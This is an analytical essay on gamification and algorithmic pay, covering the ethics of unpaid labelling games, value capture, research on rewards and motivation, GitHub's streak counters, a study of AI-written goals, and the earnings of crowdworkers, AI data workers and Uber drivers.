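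*Digital Labor* (2012), a collection edited by Trebor Scholz, asks how to acknowledge exploitation online without denying that some people gain money or influence there. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain also sees both sides. His *Work the new digital sweatshops* (2009) begins with LiveOps, a company that sends phone calls to freelancers. After Hurricane Katrina, it found 300 people to staff a Red Cross hotline within three hours. But he warns that online contracting gets round rules on minimum wages and child labour, in a passage that Reason's *Will Someone Please Put Newsweek Out of its Misery?* quotes in order to mock it.

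Goldman replies in *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing* that the internet makes labour markets more efficient and gives people more ways to find work. This is a good argument against abolishing such work. But like the non-worseness claim, it compares the job only with having no job, and leaves open whether the worker should have gained more.

### Points instead of pay

LiveOps, also an example in Kim and Werbach's paper, gave its agents points and badges, rather than money, for completing online training. In cases like this, the company profits from the extra work while the worker receives only virtual rewards. Kim and Werbach apply Wertheimer's competitive-market test to determine whether that is exploitation.

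Most consumer apps are not exploitative by this standard. Someone who uses Nike+, which makes a game of running, could easily choose a rival. Workplace games are a less clear case. Employees can leave for a company with a different game or none, but Kim and Werbach point out that job advertisements don't always mention such games. They also think it unreasonable to expect people to resign over one, especially a game for their spare time like Microsoft's. And workers may not know enough about their other options to judge what they are giving up.

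Kim and Werbach also consider whether badges might benefit workers later. Players of World of Warcraft put up with hours of repetitive tasks, known as "grinding", to get something they want. Gamified work might likewise raise profits and eventually salaries, but salaries will rise only if managers choose to share the gains, and workers usually can't see whether they have. Another possibility is that the unfairness lies in the economy as a whole. If jobs are so dull that people welcome badges, an employer that offers them is profiting from a problem it may not have caused.

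Kim has since emphasized a different objection, which better pay would not answer. Miller reports in *Study Finds That Workplace Gamification Erodes Employee Moral Agency* that Kim's 2026 paper focuses mainly on workers who begin to act for badges instead of for the purpose of their job.

### A label worth ten cents

How much would it be fair for a firm to pay its players? Suppose, using invented figures, that a label is worth 10 cents to a firm after the costs of running its game. A teacher who plays after dinner makes 100 labels an hour and gives up nothing she minds losing. Her hour is worth $10 to the firm, which pays her nothing.

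One standard of fairness is an equal split of the gains from the deal. Each label creates a gain of 10 cents, so the firm should pay her 5. If she enjoys the game more than what she would otherwise be doing, the extra enjoyment counts as part of her share. Suppose it is worth 4 cents a label. The total gain is then 14 cents, half of that is 7, and the firm owes her the remaining 3. If the enjoyment is worth 10 cents, the firm owes her nothing. If it is worth 16, she owes the firm 3, roughly as players pay to use the games in an amusement arcade.

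Judging exploitation by whether the gains are split equally can identify the wrong person as the exploiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's revised entry gives the example of a hiker, lost in a desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If he values his life at $1 million, he gets 99.9% of the gain, so the equal-split standard would count him as the exploiter.

Wertheimer's standard, the competitive price, depends on how many people are willing to play. If firms were competing for a few players, they would bid the price up towards 10 cents. If thousands of people will happily label pictures for nothing, firms can replace anyone who asks for a cent, and the price falls to zero. The ESP Game was more like the second case. Paying the teacher nothing can therefore be fair, as long as she knows roughly what her labels are worth and has other games to choose from.

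Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds this standard too conservative. It allows a very low price whenever enough people are poor enough to take it. Richard notes in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders of low wages rely on the same idea, because it implies that exploitation occurs only in markets that work badly.

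Sample and Jeremy Snyder look instead at whether people's basic needs are met. In their view, someone who profits from a person in need without making sure that the person gets enough to live on fails to respect that person. The teacher has a salary, so by this standard too the firm would be permitted to pay her nothing.

Now suppose a tenant with no other work makes the same 100 labels an hour to pay her rent. She would accept as little as $2 an hour, but she needs $15 an hour to live.

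| Standard | Fair hourly pay for the teacher | Fair hourly pay for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $5, or less if she enjoys the game | $6 |
| Competitive price | From $0 to $10, depending on how many people will play for nothing | From $2 to $10, unless unpaid players replace her |
| Respect for need | $0 | $15 |

The tenant's $6 is the $2 that the hour costs her plus half of the remaining $8. The $15 figure is a problem for the needs standard, because no firm can keep paying that much for labels worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty, that it would be odd if each customer of an apple seller had to cover the seller's needs for the day. The tenant's poverty may call for help from the state as well as, or instead of, a higher price from the firm.

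Software could make the tenant's position worse. A program that maximises the value of labels minus what it pays for them would do best by paying each person the lowest rate they will accept, which is nothing for the teacher and just over $2 for the tenant. It wouldn't need data on her rent, only a record that she keeps working when the rate drops. John Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100, because a fair price depends on the general market and not on one buyer's troubles. By that rule, a rate fitted to one person's desperation is unfair even if a low rate for everyone would not be. On Benjamin Ferguson's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, the firm couldn't excuse itself by saying that it never looked at how the program set rates, because it is enough that an exploiter ought to have realised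 that the gain wronged someone.

### Three replies

The most common defence of unpaid games is that the fun compensates the players. This is largely right for the teacher, if we count only the enjoyment she wouldn't have had from another game. It fails for the tenant, who needs money for rent and can't afford to stop when the game gets dull. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that some people who work through online platforms spend considerable time and effort on earning bonuses and keeping their status, and compares this with grinding. But a World of Warcraft player who is tired of grinding can log off without losing income.

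Defenders also say that hobbyists are not workers. Wertheimer himself thinks it would be odd to accuse a hospital of exploiting its volunteers just because it doesn't pay them, since people may give their labour away. But a person has to know that she is giving her labour away, and a player who thought the ESP Game was only a game had not decided to give hers to Google. Kücklich adds that volunteers usually help non-profit organisations, whereas modders help for-profit companies. The defence also doesn't apply to the tenant, who labels for a living.

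The remaining reply is that labels have value only in bulk. If one label disappeared from a collection of a million, no buyer would pay less for the rest. Some economists have held that an employer exploits a worker only by paying less than the worker's marginal product, the amount by which output would fall without that worker. Someone who makes a single label has a marginal product close to zero. But the same is true for every label, so by this reasoning the firm could keep the whole $100,000 that a million labels are worth at 10 cents each without exploiting anyone, although the players made all of them. The same reasoning would justify paying the tenant nothing, which is a good reason to reject it.

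The average value is a better guide, though it ignores differences in quality. At the invented price of 10 cents a label, the ESP Game's labels from its first four months would have been worth about $127,000, or $9.30 per player. Sending such small sums to thousands of strangers might cost more than it was worth, which is a reason to share the gain in another way, such as publishing the labels for anyone to use. The tenant would earn $10 an hour for her labels at the average value, so the firm does not have that excuse for paying her nothing. It can only say that it cannot afford to pay her more than $10 an hour.

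## Whether the incentives leave people's own aims intact

Fair pay would answer only some of the objections to these incentives. Suppose a volunteer photographs wheelchair ramps because she wants her city to be more accessible, and an app gives her a point for each picture. Defenders say the points help her do what she already wants to do, on evenings when she would otherwise stay home. Critics say that after a month she may want the points rather than a more accessible city.

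It can be hard to tell from someone's behaviour whether an incentive has changed her aims. A volunteer who takes photos to help wheelchair users has time one evening to photograph either an awkward ramp at a hospital or ten dropped kerbs on a quiet street. The kerbs earn ten points and the ramp earns one, although a photo of the ramp would help far more people. If she chooses the kerbs because 500 points buy a gift voucher, she may care about wheelchair users as much as ever and also want the voucher. If there is no voucher and she goes home thinking she has done ten times as much good, her idea of her goal has changed. One useful test is to take the points away and see what she does next.

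### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) names this deeper change in *Value Capture*. Value capture happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meets a simplified version of them, usually a number. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen describes how two friends of a relative skipped operas and cancelled dinners on a European holiday because they had not reached their daily Fitbit step targets. He doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

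The same metric can capture one person's values while only putting pressure on another person. Nguyen draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into a magazine's rankings of American law schools. A school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so its administrators had to pursue a higher rank even if their own values hadn't changed. Nguyen regards that as a bad incentive. But most prospective students seemed to care about the rankings directly. Prospective students used to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education, but many now assumed they wanted the "best" school on the list.

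A person can use a number without undergoing value capture. They might count steps to feel better, check after a few months whether they do, and give up the counter if they don't. Nguyen excludes cases like this because the person is still guided by a fuller idea of health.

People can also be captured without knowing it. Nguyen describes an academic who would still say he values truth and understanding, but who judges each of his articles by its citation count. The volunteer might likewise judge every evening by her points while sincerely telling a researcher that she cares about wheelchair users, so a questionnaire about her values would not detect the change.

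Nguyen objects that people who take a score as it stands stop adjusting their values to fit their own lives. His objection does not depend on anyone being tricked, or on the value coming from outside, since most people get their first values from parents, friends and teachers. When he began rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to do them with as much control as he could, and came home restored. He learned from his dread that the first goal was wrong for him, though other climbers thrive on it. He is undecided about whether value capture also violates a person's autonomy.

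### Scores in games and scores in institutions

Nguyen does not object to keeping score. In Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), an interview about his book *The Score*, he recalls the board-game designer Reiner Knizia saying that the scoring system was his most important tool, because players learn from it what to care about. Players adopt those goals when they start a game and drop them when it ends. While playing, they usually know that they also have other reasons to play, which is why a marathon runner who wants to reach the finish doesn't take a taxi there.

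Nguyen thinks pursuing points in a game is safe because people can choose among thousands of games and the points rarely affect anything outside the game. But few people can choose how their employer or university scores them, and those scores determine who gets jobs and money.

Institutional scores also have to be crude. Following the historian Theodore Porter, Nguyen explains that a large organisation needs numbers that mean the same thing to people who share little background. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller where the soil was fertile, and only locals could judge its size. A distant official can work with acres, which are the same size everywhere, but can't tell from the acreage whether the land will support a family. The volunteer's points are like acres, since the hospital ramp and a dropped kerb count the same.

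Nguyen doubts that better metrics would solve the problem, because they too would have to be simple and fixed. But he thinks the loss is sometimes worth it, because millions of people can work together to raise vaccination rates only if they agree on what to count. He sees much less to gain from everyone sharing one measure of fitness or of good music.

Software weakens part of this argument. A program can give each person different points for the same action, so its scores need not be standardised as grades are. It could learn to offer our volunteer ten points for the hospital ramp. But it can only fit the score to something it measures. The streak counter described earlier had milestones fitted very closely to one worker's bedtime, to get more labels from her. Nguyen told Science Friday that at a conference he asked researchers who were building AI to make art how they defined good art.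 They were using hours of engagement from a Netflix database, and said they would use a better measure if he could show them one at that scale, but he didn't think there was one.

### When a cruder value is better

Simplifying a value can also help people. In *The Value of Value Capture*, a reply to an earlier book by Nguyen, Ridge (2021) distinguishes values that are wrong because they are inaccurate from values that are wrong because they make the person's life go worse. Inaccurate values usually also make the person's life go worse, but Ridge thinks addiction is an exception.

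He imagines someone who would ideally drink in moderation but is at high risk of alcoholism. Any one glass of wine is pleasant and very unlikely to do harm, so this person always has a good reason to drink the next one, but after enough glasses the risk is far too high. An app that counts sober days and awards a chip at each milestone can help them believe that they must never drink. They are better off with this belief, even though it is cruder than the truth.

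The example works only if the drinks add to one another's danger in a way that someone who weighs each glass separately will miss. If every glass carried the same small, independent risk and was worth drinking, a thousand of them would be worth drinking too. With that condition, the argument is sound, and it applies to more than addiction. Someone putting off a report can find a good reason every day of the month to wait one more day, and Lieder's optimal points helped with this kind of problem.

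Ridge, who defends gamification, thinks it is most promising when people take it up to motivate themselves, and he shares other critics' worries about its use at work. The two uses also differ in who gains. The drinker chose the target, and the count of sober days goes up only when they do what they set out to do. The owner of a labelling app profits from every label, including labels the worker would have been wiser not to make.

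Nguyen could accept most of this, since he says that value capture has benefits as well as drawbacks. On Science Friday, he praised the story of a listener who began hiking the Appalachian Trail with his remaining dog after the other died. The man set himself a target of 300 miles in a year and recorded each hike in a spreadsheet. He became obsessed with it, and it brought him closer to his dog. Nguyen called this the ideal case because the man used the score to get an experience he wanted, so being absorbed in a score is evidently not the problem in itself.

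### Rewards and interest

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments much like the test of removing the volunteer's points. Typically, people work on an enjoyable puzzle, and only some of them get a reward. The experimenter then leaves them alone and records how long they carry on when there is nothing to earn. Psychologists treat that time as a measure of intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake.

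Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 of these studies in 1999. When people had expected a reward just for working on the task, their later free-choice activity was 0.40 standard deviations lower, a small to medium effect. The drop was 0.36 when the reward depended on finishing and 0.28 when it depended on doing well. Positive feedback raised free-choice activity by 0.33.

Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce disputed the general lesson in a 2001 meta-analysis. They found that rewards increased people's later interest in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards reduced interest when people expected them and the rewards had little to do with performance, but rewards for meeting a definite standard could leave interest unchanged or raise it. The two teams disagreed sharply about how worried teachers and employers should be. Yet both sets of results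 suggest that offering people a routine payment for something they already enjoy is risky.

If so, the danger is greater for the volunteer than for someone who labels pavements for a few cents and never cared about pavements. The danger also depends on the kind of points. Foldit's score is close to feedback, while a point for every photograph, good or bad, is closer to a reward for turning up. Most of these experiments were short, however, and many used money or prizes, so they are only a rough guide to an app that someone opens every day for a year.

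Research on gamification itself is more encouraging. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 35 educational interventions with about 2,500 participants, Li, Hew and Du found that students' intrinsic motivation was slightly higher with gamified learning than without it, by about 0.26 standard deviations. Using points evidently doesn't have to reduce people's interest at the time. But a student who enjoys a gamified course may be enjoying the game, and the comparison doesn't show whether the student will still want to study the subject after the game ends.

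Reviews of gamification's harms have a different weakness. Al-Msallam, Xi and Hamari (2023), in *Unethical Gamification*, searched for papers that linked gamification with words such as "exploit", "addiction" and "dark side", and kept 25 of the 654 they found. Sixteen discussed psychological distress, thirteen exploitation, ten poor performance and seven demotivation. Some described people who became so preoccupied with points or their place on a leaderboard that they did their main task badly. These numbers show what researchers worry about but not how often the harms occur, because the search was for papers about harm and only seven of the 25 used experiments. Points featured in 16 of the papers, more than any other element, but that may only be because designers use them so often.

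### GitHub removes its streak counters

A change at GitHub, the largest site for sharing and developing open-source software, comes closer to showing what happens when a score disappears from people's everyday lives. Until May 2016, each developer's profile showed how many days in a row they had contributed something and their longest such streak. GitHub then removed both counters without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) reconstructs the streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions and compares them before and after the change.

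Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 went on to exceed 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began a year later. Developers had also been doing just enough to keep their streaks alive. In streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with only a single contribution fell from 36% before the change to 32% afterwards. Towards the end of long streaks, it fell from over 40% to about 36%.

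People also did slightly less of their work at weekends. For developers who had kept up a streak of 20 days or more, the weekend share of contributions fell from 24.3% to 24.0%, and for all developers the drop was under a tenth of a percentage point. Moldon and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with false dates for the change. They found no drop as large in the weeks before the real change, but they found similar ones that autumn. The counters probably led some people to work on days they would otherwise have taken off, but the average effect was tiny.

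More than 1,600 of the developers had a definite goal, having copied a template for a challenge such as writing code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up their streaks within days after the counters were removed. Others carried on to 100 days and then stopped almost at once, many before day 105. The first group seems to have depended on the counter, while the second kept pursuing their target without it, perhaps because the template included a journal for recording progress.

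Moldon and colleagues also argue that developers had been copying their friends. Before the change, 38.6% of those who had achieved an eight-day streak were connected to someone else who had, compared with 26.5% a year later. Part of that fall occurred because fewer people had achieved such streaks. A measure of clustering that allows for this hardly changed for eight-day streaks (0.089 before and 0.091 after) but fell by more than half for 32-day streaks, from 0.045 to 0.021. If friends influenced one another, they did so mainly over long streaks.

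The study shows that a number with no money attached had become a reason to act, strong enough to bring people back on days when they had little to contribute. Moldon and colleagues doubt that those single contributions were of much use, though they did not measure quality. Whether this is value capture depends on the developers' motives, which the records do not include. Employers look at GitHub profiles, so some developers may have kept up a streak to look reliable, as the law school administrators chased their ranking. Others may have used the counter to make themselves practise, and lost a helpful tool. GitHub hid the counters from developers and their visitors at the same time, so the study can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't suggest that people lost interest in programming.

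### Goals that a language model wrote

A score affects how someone pursues a goal. Language models can now write the goal too, and productivity apps and coaching services already offer this feature. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested how having a model write people's goals affects their motivation.

The participants were 470 American adults who had not yet made a New Year's resolution for 2026. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Half then read a short explanation of "SMART" goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three of their own. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals based on what they had just written. These participants had to retype the goals word for word, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing. Two weeks later, 332 people came back and reported whether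 they had done anything about each goal.

| Measure | People wrote their own goals | The model wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence of achieving them (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

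The model's goals were clearly better in form. Another language model scored all the goals, and human raters who checked 90 of them agreed. Yet people who received the model's goals cared less about them, remembered them less accurately two weeks later and did less to pursue them. They were also less confident of success, though Chi and colleagues had expected the clearer goals to make them at least as confident.

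Chi and colleagues explain the gap by psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". On this theory, people come to feel that way about a goal by putting effort into it, knowing it well and having control over it. Someone who writes a goal does all three, whereas someone who receives one has no part in choosing it over another. To test this, they calculated how much of the gap remained after accounting for ownership. No significant difference remained in importance or confidence, and ownership accounted for about 32% of the effect on action. The quality of the goals explained none of the gap in commitment, importance or confidence.

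The explanation is plausible but less certain than the gap itself. Chi and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, but they could not randomize how much ownership people felt. The estimated effect of ownership on action was also imprecise, ranging from almost nothing to twice the central estimate. The goals also differed between the two groups in content as well as authorship. A model that has read 100 words about someone's year may propose a well-formed goal that the person doesn't much want. Such a goal would feel foreign, seem unimportant and lead to little action, even if the person had no objection to AI writing it. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting people choose from several model-written goals, or by giving some people goals close to ones they had already written.

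Commitment fell most among people with little general confidence in their own abilities. Having the model write the goals lowered their commitment by 1.57 points on the seven-point scale through its effect on ownership, compared with 1.01 points for people with high confidence. Chi and colleagues think that less confident people are also the most likely to ask AI for help. A company that looked only at who used its goal-writing tool might conclude that the tool served these people especially well.

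The study has other limits. Participants reported their own actions, and a single small step counted as action. They had to accept the model's goals unchanged, while real apps usually let users edit them. Two weeks may also be too short for people to come to see an assigned goal as their own, as they often do with goals set by a teacher or coach.

Above all, these were personal goals, which go unmet unless the person who holds them acts. By contrast, a tourist paid eight dollars to photograph a station entrance doesn't need to feel that the guide for wheelchair users is their own project, and the picture is just as useful if they forget about it the next day. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI agent can hire people successfully. They are more relevant to the ramp volunteer and to any app that claims to help people with their own lives.

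### Help with forming goals

The findings favour tools that help people work out and pursue their own goals over tools that give them a finished goal or a score. Chi and colleagues recommend that users write the first draft and the model suggests changes. An app could also ask, "Does this feel like your goal?" and return to the draft if the answer is no. They suggest offering less confident users more questions, examples and choices, while still leaving the writing to them.

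There is only indirect evidence on AI designs meant to leave people's own aims intact, and it is mixed. In one experiment, chatbots guided people through writing their own goals. The goals improved, but people were no more committed to them. In another, people who set career goals with an AI coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who answered a similar written questionnaire. Much of the benefit may come from stopping to think, which does not require AI. On this evidence, helping people write their own goals is the safer design, but nobody has shown that it makes them much more likely to act.

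Letting a model choose the goal at all also calls for some caution. Lieder's optimal points worked because the researchers had already fixed the participants' goal, and choosing a goal well is harder. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A cautionary tale about AI-generated goal suggestions*, call setting and prioritising goals perhaps the most crucial and most challenging kind of decision people make, and their title is a warning about handing it to AI. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that language models choose differently from people when both are free to set their own goals. A model that picks goals for its users could therefore lead them away from what they would have tried themselves, even if its operator has nothing to gain.

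The evidence on scores shows what the risks are more clearly than how common they are. Points look safest when people choose them for their own purposes, can change or ignore them, and learn something from them about how well they are doing. They look riskier when they are public, never end, and count activity regardless of its worth, as GitHub's streaks did.

The research lacks a long study that follows people's aims as well as their activity. The GitHub study covers a year on either side of the change but includes no questions about what people wanted, while Chi and colleagues asked in detail but followed people for only two weeks. In a better study, researchers might recruit several hundred new ramp volunteers, ask each what they hoped to achieve, and give points to a randomly chosen half. After a year, they would take the points away and see who still photographed the hospital ramp. They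 would need to ask about aims at the start because volunteers whose values had changed might not regret spending a year on dropped kerbs.

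## Whether the people who do the work get fair terms

Few people who label pictures for a fee or drive for an app took up the work because they believed in it, so a bonus has little intrinsic motivation to displace. They care more about how much they earn, how steady it is and who pays for the hours when no work arrives. Researchers know a good deal about these conditions, but mostly from records that workers volunteered, because the companies publish little.

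### Earnings on Mechanical Turk

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of crowdworkers' earnings, but it is now dated. It used records from a browser plug-in that workers had installed to see what tasks paid per hour, covering 2,676 people and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, or about $2 after a correction for people who had several tasks open at once. Only about 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

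Yet the average requester paid $11.58 an hour. Both figures can be right because a few low-paying requesters posted most of the work. If nine requesters each post one task at $12 an hour and another posts a thousand at $2, the average requester pays $11 and nearly every worker earns $2. On Mechanical Turk, half the requesters posted six tasks or fewer, while one posted more than 400,000.

Unpaid time lowered earnings further. Workers gave up on about one task in eight before submitting it, and these tasks took up almost a third of all recorded hours. Hara and colleagues could not see why. The instructions may have been unclear, or the page may have broken. Some of this time was probably not work. The typical abandoned task lasted 28 seconds but the average was over six minutes, which suggests that a few people left a task open and walked away. Workers spent another 4,600 hours in short gaps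 between tasks. This figure must understate their search time, because Hara and colleagues counted only gaps of up to a minute.

Rejected work cost workers the least, although they often complain about it. Requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks for which the plug-in recorded a decision. But a rejection also lowers a worker's approval rate, and more than a third of the tasks were open only to workers with a high enough rate. So a worker who doubts that a requester will accept their work has a reason to abandon it and go unpaid for the time already spent. The approval rate is therefore an incentive that can reduce workers' earnings even when requesters reject almost nothing.

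US legislators cited the $1.77 figure in a letter about the conditions of data workers, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The figure is based mostly on tasks from 2016, and the work has changed a great deal since.

### People who train AI models

AI companies now pay people to write questions for a chatbot, draft ideal answers and list the standards a good answer should meet. Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed several hundred people who do small online tasks, many of them for AI training, for *Data Work in Egypt* (2025) and found that they earned an average of $1.22 an hour.

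The Egyptian rate is slightly above the country's average hourly wage of $1.01. But the workers earned only $58.76 a month from the platforms, well below the monthly minimum wage of about $147, because they spent an average of only 12.3 hours a week on them. Nearly half had another job. This could be a reasonable deal for someone topping up a salary, but it is a poor one for someone who needs full-time work and can't get enough tasks. Three-quarters of respondents said they depended on the platforms to pay their bills.

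Pay was also unsteady. Raymond and colleagues measured how much each person's earnings varied over three months, and for the largest group the variation was greater than their average earnings. One worker said an intermediary in the payment chain held the money for 39 days. Another said that people who complained together about a rate cut were banned.

American data workers earn far more, but many have similar complaints. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 people and 15 interviews. The respondents' median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, about a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. For someone with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week reduce pay to $13.59 an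 hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. AWU-CWA is a trade union and TechEquity an advocacy group, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages may not hold for all American data workers.

Even well-paid projects can end without notice. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya, a writer who had lost her content marketing work to AI. An AI interviewed her for a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She signed a contract and agreed to install monitoring software on her computer. The work was interesting and the pay was good, and she began saving for a deposit on a flat. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

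Mercor soon offered her another project, with a briefing 45 minutes later on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. She had just seen one job disappear, so nobody needed to design a bonus to keep her working that night.

Some of these complaints have reached courts and regulators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a December 2024 SFGATE report on a lawsuit accusing Scale AI, another large supplier of training data, of widespread wage theft. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes similar accusations against the outsourcing companies that manage this work for large technology firms. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports that the privacy group noyb announced complaints in October 2026 about how Scale AI's platform, Outlier, tracks its 900,000 workers. These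 are allegations, and they don't show how common underpayment is across the industry.

### How driver bonuses work

Ride-hailing and delivery companies use a few standard incentives. A quest pays a lump sum to a driver who completes a set number of trips by a deadline. A streak bonus pays extra for several trips in a row, and a driver who turns one down usually has to start again. Surge pricing raises the rate where passengers outnumber drivers, and the app shows drivers those areas on a map or in a message.

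In *The House Always Wins*, the legal scholar Veena Dubal describes an Uber driver named Domingo who was one ride short of a quest, a $100 bonus for completing 96 rides in a week. He relied on these bonuses to make ends meet, but the offers changed every week, and some weeks his friends got one and he didn't.

Spread over 96 rides, the $100 bonus is worth $1.04 a ride, but Domingo gets none of it until he completes ride 96. Suppose each ride pays $10 and, by the end of the week, costs him $12 in fuel and time he would rather spend at home. He would stop if there were no bonus, but with one, his decision depends on how many more rides he needs to reach 96.

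| Rides left | Fares | Cost to him | Bonus | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $600 | $720 | $100 | −$20 |
| 20 | $200 | $240 | $100 | $60 |
| 1 | $10 | $12 | $100 | $98 |

With 60 rides left, Domingo goes home. With fewer than 50 left, he does better to carry on, although he loses $2 on every ride until the last. The final ride is worth $110 to him, so he would accept it even if it took him across the city and cost him $100. Apart from his need for the money, this resembles the badges on Stack Overflow, which motivated people most when they were close to earning one.

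Instead of a lump sum for completing 96 rides, Uber could pay an extra $1.04 per ride. A driver who completed all 96 would earn about the same, and one who fell short would keep the bonus he had earned so far. But with 20 rides left, Domingo would lose 96 cents on each remaining ride and go home, whereas the lump sum keeps him driving.

Domingo also can't get the last ride through effort alone, because Uber decides who receives each request. The company knows how many rides he needs, but he can't check whether that affects when his next request arrives.

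Some offers have further conditions. In April 2016, Uber offered a random group of drivers in Orange County, California, an extra 10% for three weeks. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Value of Flexible Work* that drivers had to accept 90% of the requests they received, and that only trips starting inside the county counted. A driver who wanted the bonus therefore had to give up most of the freedom to refuse a bad trip, and one who took a passenger to the airport in Los Angeles got no bonus on the way back. In the first week, drivers with the offer worked an average of 12.28 hours, and drivers without it worked 12.32.

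### Uber's pay and prices in Britain

The best evidence on how pay changes when software sets it comes from Britain. Uber used to pay drivers there by time and distance and keep a fixed 25% of the fare. In February 2023, it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that it only partly discloses. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares the periods before and after the change, using records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records came from 258 drivers, who used data protection law to obtain them from Uber with help from the non-profit Worker Info Exchange.

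The drivers' hourly earnings depend on which time counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a request to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2021. Both sets of figures below are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract the cost of fuel, insurance or repairs.

| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
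|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition of work | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's definition of work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The difference between the two rows implies that drivers spent about 60% of their time collecting or carrying passengers before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed the same, their pay would have fallen by only about 3%. Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay for the driving itself. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had taken on too many new people, and one pointed out that it costs the company nothing to have all of them on the road at once.

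Uber's average cut stayed at about 25%, as the company had said it would, but its median cut rose to 29%. On some trips, Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to keep the largest share of the most expensive fares, on which drivers earned less per minute. Under the old system, drivers automatically gained when Uber charged a passenger more. Now they can't tell whether they do, because the app doesn't show the fare for each trip and Uber forbids drivers to ask.

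Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had worked similar hours and had similar experience, but the drivers who earned more tended to accept more of the trips they were offered.

Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became harder to predict. They trained simple statistical models to estimate the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below zero is worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The models were evidently fragile, since one trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips. Uber had also changed how it recorded some payments in 2022, so the −54 may not mean that drivers' experience had stopped being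 useful. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so drivers may have been able to learn the new pattern.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't prove dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, and drivers already unhappy with Uber may have been more willing to share their records. But the study is much better evidence than a collection of complaints, because its figures come from Uber's own systems.

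### Different pay for the same trip

Dubal's main concern is that companies can use software to pay people differently for the same work. Dubal (2023) named this practice in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*. Kala (2025) summarises it as paying individuals different hourly wages for the same task, based on preferences an algorithm has inferred, and compares it to a shop charging each customer the most they are willing to pay. A company would similarly offer each worker the least they are willing to accept, as in the earlier example where the program paid the tenant just over $2 an hour.

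Dubal based her argument on several years of ethnography, observing workers and talking to them at length. This is a good way to learn how unpredictable pay affects people's lives, but it can't show how a company's program calculates that pay. A small test by two brothers who drove for Uber has a similar limit. WFDD (2023) reports that they sat in the same room with their apps open and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. They could only guess why. Uber might have judged that one brother would work for less, or it might have been testing two prices at random.

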